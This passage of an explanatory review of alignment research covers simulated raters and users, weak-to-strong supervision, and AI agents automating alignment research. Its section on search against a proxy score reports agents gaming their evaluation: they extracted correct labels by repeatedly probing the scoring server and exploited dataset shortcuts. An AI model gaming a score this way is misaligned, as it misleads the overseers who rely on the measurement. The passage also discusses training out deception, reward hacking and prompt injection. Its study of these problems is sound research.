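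Without the random reversals, the simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). The two procedures ranked the models in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 (1 means identical rankings). Some of these models were much better or worse than the rest, which makes a high correlation easier to get, but the correlation was still 0.94 among the models that Dubois and colleagues had trained themselves.

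The table shows how much each method changed the model's *win rate*, the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred its answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

| Method | Change with simulated raters | Change with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a form of reinforcement learning | +10.1 points | +10.8 |
| Choosing the best of 1,024 answers | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Training on answers chosen this way | +5.2 | +1.4 |
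| Training on the preferred answer in each pair | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The simulation ranked all four methods correctly and was very close on PPO. It was less accurate on the other three, but each change has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance may account for much of the difference.

A high rank correlation can also hide a large error. Simulated raters preferred ChatGPT to the PPO model by 14.6 points in win rate, while people preferred the PPO model by 2.2. This barely affected the correlation because the two models were next to each other in both rankings. Part of the difference arose because the simulated and human procedures produced different PPO models. The simulation correctly predicted that PPO would work with human preferences, but when people rated the PPO model trained on simulated preferences, its win rate was only 43%, slightly below the 44% it had before that training.

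Dubois and colleagues' experiments with people also showed over-optimisation. As models got higher scores from the reward model, their win rates with human judges rose and then fell. The pool of simulated raters reproduced this pattern. With a single GPT-4 rater, which agreed with people at least as often as the pool did, win rates did not fall, so researchers relying on it would have optimised for too long. The single rater was more consistent than people, whose varied choices probably make the reward model worse. Choosing the simulated rater that agreed most with people would therefore have given a worse forecast of training.

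A simple calculation shows how a rater can disagree with people often and still rank methods correctly. Suppose people prefer a model's answers in a proportion *h* of comparisons, and a simulated rater randomly reverses a proportion *e* of their choices. The simulated win rate is

*h*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *h*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*h*

If a model judge reverses the human preference at the same rate in every comparison, and that rate is below 50%, a large enough test still puts the methods in the right order. But the differences between methods shrink. At a rate of 35%, a ten-point difference in win rate would shrink to three points. *AlpacaFarm*'s gains didn't shrink like this, perhaps because many disagreements were over close cases on which people also disagreed with each other.

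Larger tests don't correct a systematic bias. If raters prefer long answers, a method that makes answers longer will look better than it is. Both the people and the simulated raters in *AlpacaFarm* had this preference, and PPO lengthened the answers. The two groups could therefore agree on a ranking partly because they shared this bias.

### Simulated users

Researchers also use language models to play the customers or students an AI assistant works with. This reverses the Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a person plays the machine.

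Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks. The same AI agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most simulated users made the agent's job easier by being cooperative and supplying details early. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a model to behave more like their participants, some of its behavior became more realistic, but it predicted the agent's success rate less accurately.

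Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five simulated runs had succeeded. The simulated average was therefore 50% by design, and the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. These averages were similar only because larger errors cancelled out. Within each difficulty level, the simulated and human rates differed by 15.1 points on average. On tasks that the agent had never completed with a simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time.

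Seshadri and colleagues' choice of tasks probably exaggerates this difference. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so even new simulated runs would probably have succeeded on some of these tasks. The choice of tasks can't easily explain why the simulation was more accurate for some groups than for others. The average error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

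Each of these studies based its main comparison on a single agent, so neither shows whether simulated users would rank several agents correctly. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared nine assistants using 909 conversations in which people got help with mathematics or writing a document. Simulated users had similar conversations, and GPT-4o rated the assistants. Dou and colleagues grouped the ratings by assistant and type of task, and calculated their rank correlation with people's ratings.

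| Conversations that GPT-4o rated | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, no profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated user with a profile of a real user | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Real user | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The last row works like an oracle test, because GPT-4o rates real conversations. On writing, most of the remaining error came from the simulated conversations, so a better simulated user would help more than a better rater. The simulation also had an advantage, because the researchers had extracted the profiles from the same real conversations it was meant to reproduce.

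Close agreement with human ratings of single conversations may be impossible, because people disagree so much with each other. When two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, 41.9% of the pairs gave ratings more than a point apart on a ten-point scale. Still, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that models trained to simulate users matched the human ratings of these conversations better than models that only had instructions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work by Naous and colleagues in which assistants performed substantially worse with more realistic simulated users, which were trained on real conversations.

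### Which results carry over to people

The evidence best supports using models to rank methods or systems that differ clearly, and rankings of close ones are less reliable. *GAUGE* (2026), which ranked 25 agents, reports rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.93 when two different models played the user, but with the second model the correlation fell to 0.51 among 11 agents of nearly equal quality. Changing the simulated user can also change the size of a measured effect even when the ranking holds. On a matched set of conversations, the rate at which the user seemed satisfied although the agent had failed was 66.7% with one model and 43.6% with the other.

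Apparent agreement between models and people can also depend on the model used to measure it. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tests whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interprets the reactions of both groups, so any bias it has could affect both rankings and make them look more alike.

The evidence is mixed even on whether model judges rank oversight methods as people do. All of Rahman and colleagues' judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people improved with debate but not with consultancy, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved with neither. Rahman and colleagues' debaters had sources that the judges lacked, whereas the models in Carro and colleagues' experiment probably already knew many of the facts. A model judge is therefore more likely to predict the human result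 when it knows as little about the answer as the people it stands in for.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. The same approach would suit oversight experiments, though a small human sample could confirm only large differences. *AlpacaFarm*'s results suggest that researchers should also repeat the training with human preferences, because a method can work with both simulated and human raters even when people find the model trained on simulated preferences no better.

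## Weak models in place of human supervisors

Researchers designed the simulated raters in the previous section to judge about as well as the people they replaced. Burns and colleagues instead wanted a stand-in for a person supervising a much smarter system, so they had a small language model supervise a large one. The large model has probably already learned most of what the task requires, so even poor labels might be enough to show it which task to do, but if it simply imitates its supervisor, it will repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues call it *weak-to-strong generalisation* when the large model ends up more accurate than the labels it learned from.

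### One model supervising another

Researchers first train the small model, the *weak supervisor*, on correct labels and have it label new examples. They then train the large model, the *strong student*, on those labels, including the wrong ones. The baseline is the supervisor's score, and the ceiling is the score of another copy of the large model trained on correct labels. Debate is meant to improve the supervisor's judgments, but here they stay poor, and the result depends on what the student learns from them.

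Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

| Task | Share recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
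| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs closer in size | Training a series of models, each labelling data for the next larger one |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added 10 to 20 points |

The last task, reward modelling, is the closest to how developers use human supervision, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings might work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers find better methods.

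The confidence term reinforces the student's own answers when they conflict with the labels. In effect, the student trains on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and its own current answer, with that answer rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. With equal weights, the training target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student will go on answering yes. Without the confidence term, training would pull the student's probability towards 0.3.

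Without such a term, students of much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisors' errors. Using the correct labels to decide when to stop training raised the share recovered on the language tasks by 15 points compared with training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because a real supervisor would not have those labels.

### Differences from human supervision

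Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will have been trained on enormous amounts of human writing and be good at predicting what a person would say, so they could easily learn to give the answer their supervisor expects. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Second, the student's pretraining data probably included examples of people doing similar tasks well. No such examples will exist for tasks that only a superhuman system can do, so the abilities those tasks require may be harder to bring out.

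The researchers tested the second concern on a small scale with image models that had learned without labels. An older, weaker image classifier supervised these models, and they still did much better than the classifier. The researchers also suggested checking the whole analogy by having schoolchildren supervise the strongest available models.

A small model could also be as accurate as a human supervisor and still be a poor substitute. Suppose a student can learn only straight lines. It will average out most of the error in labels that scatter around the correct line, but it will fully copy the error in labels that follow a line with the wrong slope. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for a broad class of simple learners. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the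 other. Language models are far more complicated than these learners, but if the principle carries over, researchers need to match the kinds of mistakes people make as well as the number.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about safety training. It examines four training procedures on data about harmful and helpful answers, and warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong on the examples its supervisor is weakest on, a problem that average accuracy can hide.

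### The improvements on open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. Llama beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25 language datasets. The other four were uninformative because every model scored almost perfectly on them.

Attempts to improve on plain training mostly failed. The team had the trained student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. They also tried three changes to the training objective, and used simple classifiers on the student's internal activity to replace or discard doubtful labels. Only the confidence term, one of the changes to the objective, showed signs of helping. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, and 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time if each result were a coin toss. But tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of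 .135 and .079, which suggests some losses were larger than the typical win.

This is consistent with the jump to nearly 80%, because Burns and colleagues also found little effect with models of roughly these sizes. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about plain training. In its theoretical model, the student's earlier training and the weak labels are both biased, and combining them generally doesn't lead to the right answer, however much data there is.

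Because the results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI argues that anyone using weak supervision would need some trustworthy labels to check whether it worked. Li and Cai prove a version of this for their simple learners. They describe two situations with the same unlabelled data and the same labels from every supervisor. A student that learns from one of the supervisors does better than that supervisor in the first situation and worse in the second, and only correct labels can distinguish the two situations.

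### Agents searching for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, search for better methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, much like the reward modelling task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

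Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours. Each had a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. They shared code and findings and could submit predictions to a server that returned the share of the gap recovered. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. The whole search cost about $18,000.

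The result shows that far better methods existed for these models and this dataset than anyone would have guessed from a score of 0.23. It doesn't show that an hour of an agent's work is worth more than an hour of a person's, because the amounts of effort were very unequal. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours. They were also adapting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

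Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' ideas to mathematics and code, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. They adjusted the settings for each dataset but not the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best idea recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned method recovered about half as much. The other idea recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

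### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. According to Anthropic's summary, this was the agents' most effective method, but according to the full account it was a different one, which had scored 0.78 on the small models. Its best configuration raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

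The method treats each label as evidence that may be wrong. It combines the label with the probabilities the untrained student gives to answers A and B, and trains the student on the resulting probabilities. It then repeats the process with the trained student's predictions. Suppose the supervisor chooses A and is right 70% of the time, while the student gives B a probability of 80%. The odds in favour of B are (0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7), or about 1.7 to one, so the method changes the label to B. If the student gives B only 55%, the odds fall to about 0.5 to one, and the label stays A.

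Wen and colleagues' explanation is that the second case was typical, meaning that the base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they measured these preferences badly because they asked the model to answer with only a single letter. Letting it reason first might have given a stronger signal. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

One attempt can show that a high score on small models does not guarantee a gain in production, but not how often such ideas fail. Even if half of them worked, a single trial would fail half the time. The test also changed the models, the data and the training system together, so we can't isolate what went wrong, and it provides no direct evidence about the 0.97 method. We also can't compare the 0.5-point gain with 0.78, because Wen and colleagues do not report the baseline and ceiling needed to express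 the gain as a share of the gap between them.

### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up in August 2026 had better results with larger models, but it used a different standard for success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. A team of five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Its score was the geometric mean of three to five benchmark scores, so a method scored zero if any benchmark failed to improve.

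The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. These percentages aren't comparable to the 0.97, because the gap here is measured against a perfect benchmark score, which a model trained on correct labels might not reach.

Chen and colleagues checked the methods in three ways that the agents had not optimised for.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A further benchmark that the agents never saw | The top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours |
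| The same training applied to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | The gain on that benchmark persisted for all ten |
| Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the conversation | Better than the untrained model for "almost every" behaviour and conversation length |

In the deception experiment, the agents worked with Gemma-2-2B, and the researchers then trained Gemma-2-9B, which is 4.5 times the size but still small. The standard was also lower than in production, because a method passed if it beat a model with no such training. On Claude Sonnet 4, the new idea would have had to add something to an established procedure.

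The agents' best methods also beat all 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven behaviours those researchers had chosen. But the researchers had at most eight hours per idea and could not revise anything after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents' result is probably too high, because it was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

### Search against a proxy score

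Wen and colleagues had tried to make their datasets hard to exploit, but the agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and chose that answer. On the code data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The agents also identified which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right.

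The scoring server was another weakness, because the agents could submit as often as they liked. An agent could change a single answer, submit again, and tell from the change in score which answer was right. Some agents used this to obtain the correct labels for the five questions they were least sure about. Others trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the version that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Limiting submissions prevented this only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

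None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, and they used the chat data for the main search because it was the hardest to exploit. But a separate test set didn't always reveal the exploits. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder or newer questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside, probably because those questions had the same patterns.

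A proxy that works for a few methods can fail after a long search, but ordinary noise does limited damage. Suppose the true gains from different methods have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the proxy adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, both normally distributed. The correlation between the proxy and the truth is then about 0.89. The best-scoring of four methods should beat the average by 11.5 points on the proxy and 9.2 in reality. The best-scoring of 1,000 should beat it by 36 points on the proxy and 29 in reality. The proxy overstates the advantage by about 25% in both cases, and the longer search still finds a much better method.

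Now suppose that one method in 500 exploits a flaw that gives it a nearly perfect score and no real benefit. A researcher who tries four methods has a 0.8% chance of including such a method, so the proxy will almost always look reliable. A search through 1,000 methods has an 86% chance of including at least one, and will then choose it. The correlation measured on the first four methods does not reveal this risk.

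The problem is worse in real searches than in this example. People usually pick methods for reasons unrelated to the proxy, such as a theory or a success on another task, but agents that see a score after each attempt keep making changes that raise it. They will therefore find flaws in the proxy faster than random sampling would. The same effect occurs when researchers over-optimise a language model against a reward model, although here the search is for a training method.

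Chen and colleagues gave some agents only one benchmark to improve. The winning method against prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is reading, closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measure the same behaviour, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Three teams worked on disguised harmful requests, each with a different benchmark, and their winning methods also made almost no difference on average on the tests they had not been optimised for. Using several benchmarks at once was therefore important to the success of the main experiment.

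Even with several benchmarks, choosing the method with the highest score wasn't clearly the best approach. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues took methods from different points in the agents' ranking and audited each one 100 times, with lower scores being safer.

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
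| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Further search might still have helped slowly, since four methods for each of two behaviours are too few to rule that out. But someone predicting the audit results from the benchmark scores would have expected a larger difference between the middle and the top.

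Searches also produce methods whose side effects are about as large as the rules allow. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, but their tests could detect only fairly large losses. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them, and every fall was just small enough to pass. In a separate week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, every candidate that scored higher than the winner was excluded for refusing too many harmless requests, and the winner only just met the limit.

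It helps to keep some tests out of the search for methods. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. Chen and colleagues used their unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so the audit was the only test that had played no part in the selection.

In one further experiment, they gave up that independence. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and the researchers used Petri scores to guide the search. The best result closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. But the 65%, like the 0.97, is the score the search was trying to raise. Chen and colleagues caution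 that it covers only the ten behaviours, and they did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents can search this way only for faults that somebody already knows how to measure, and the paper's second version has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.
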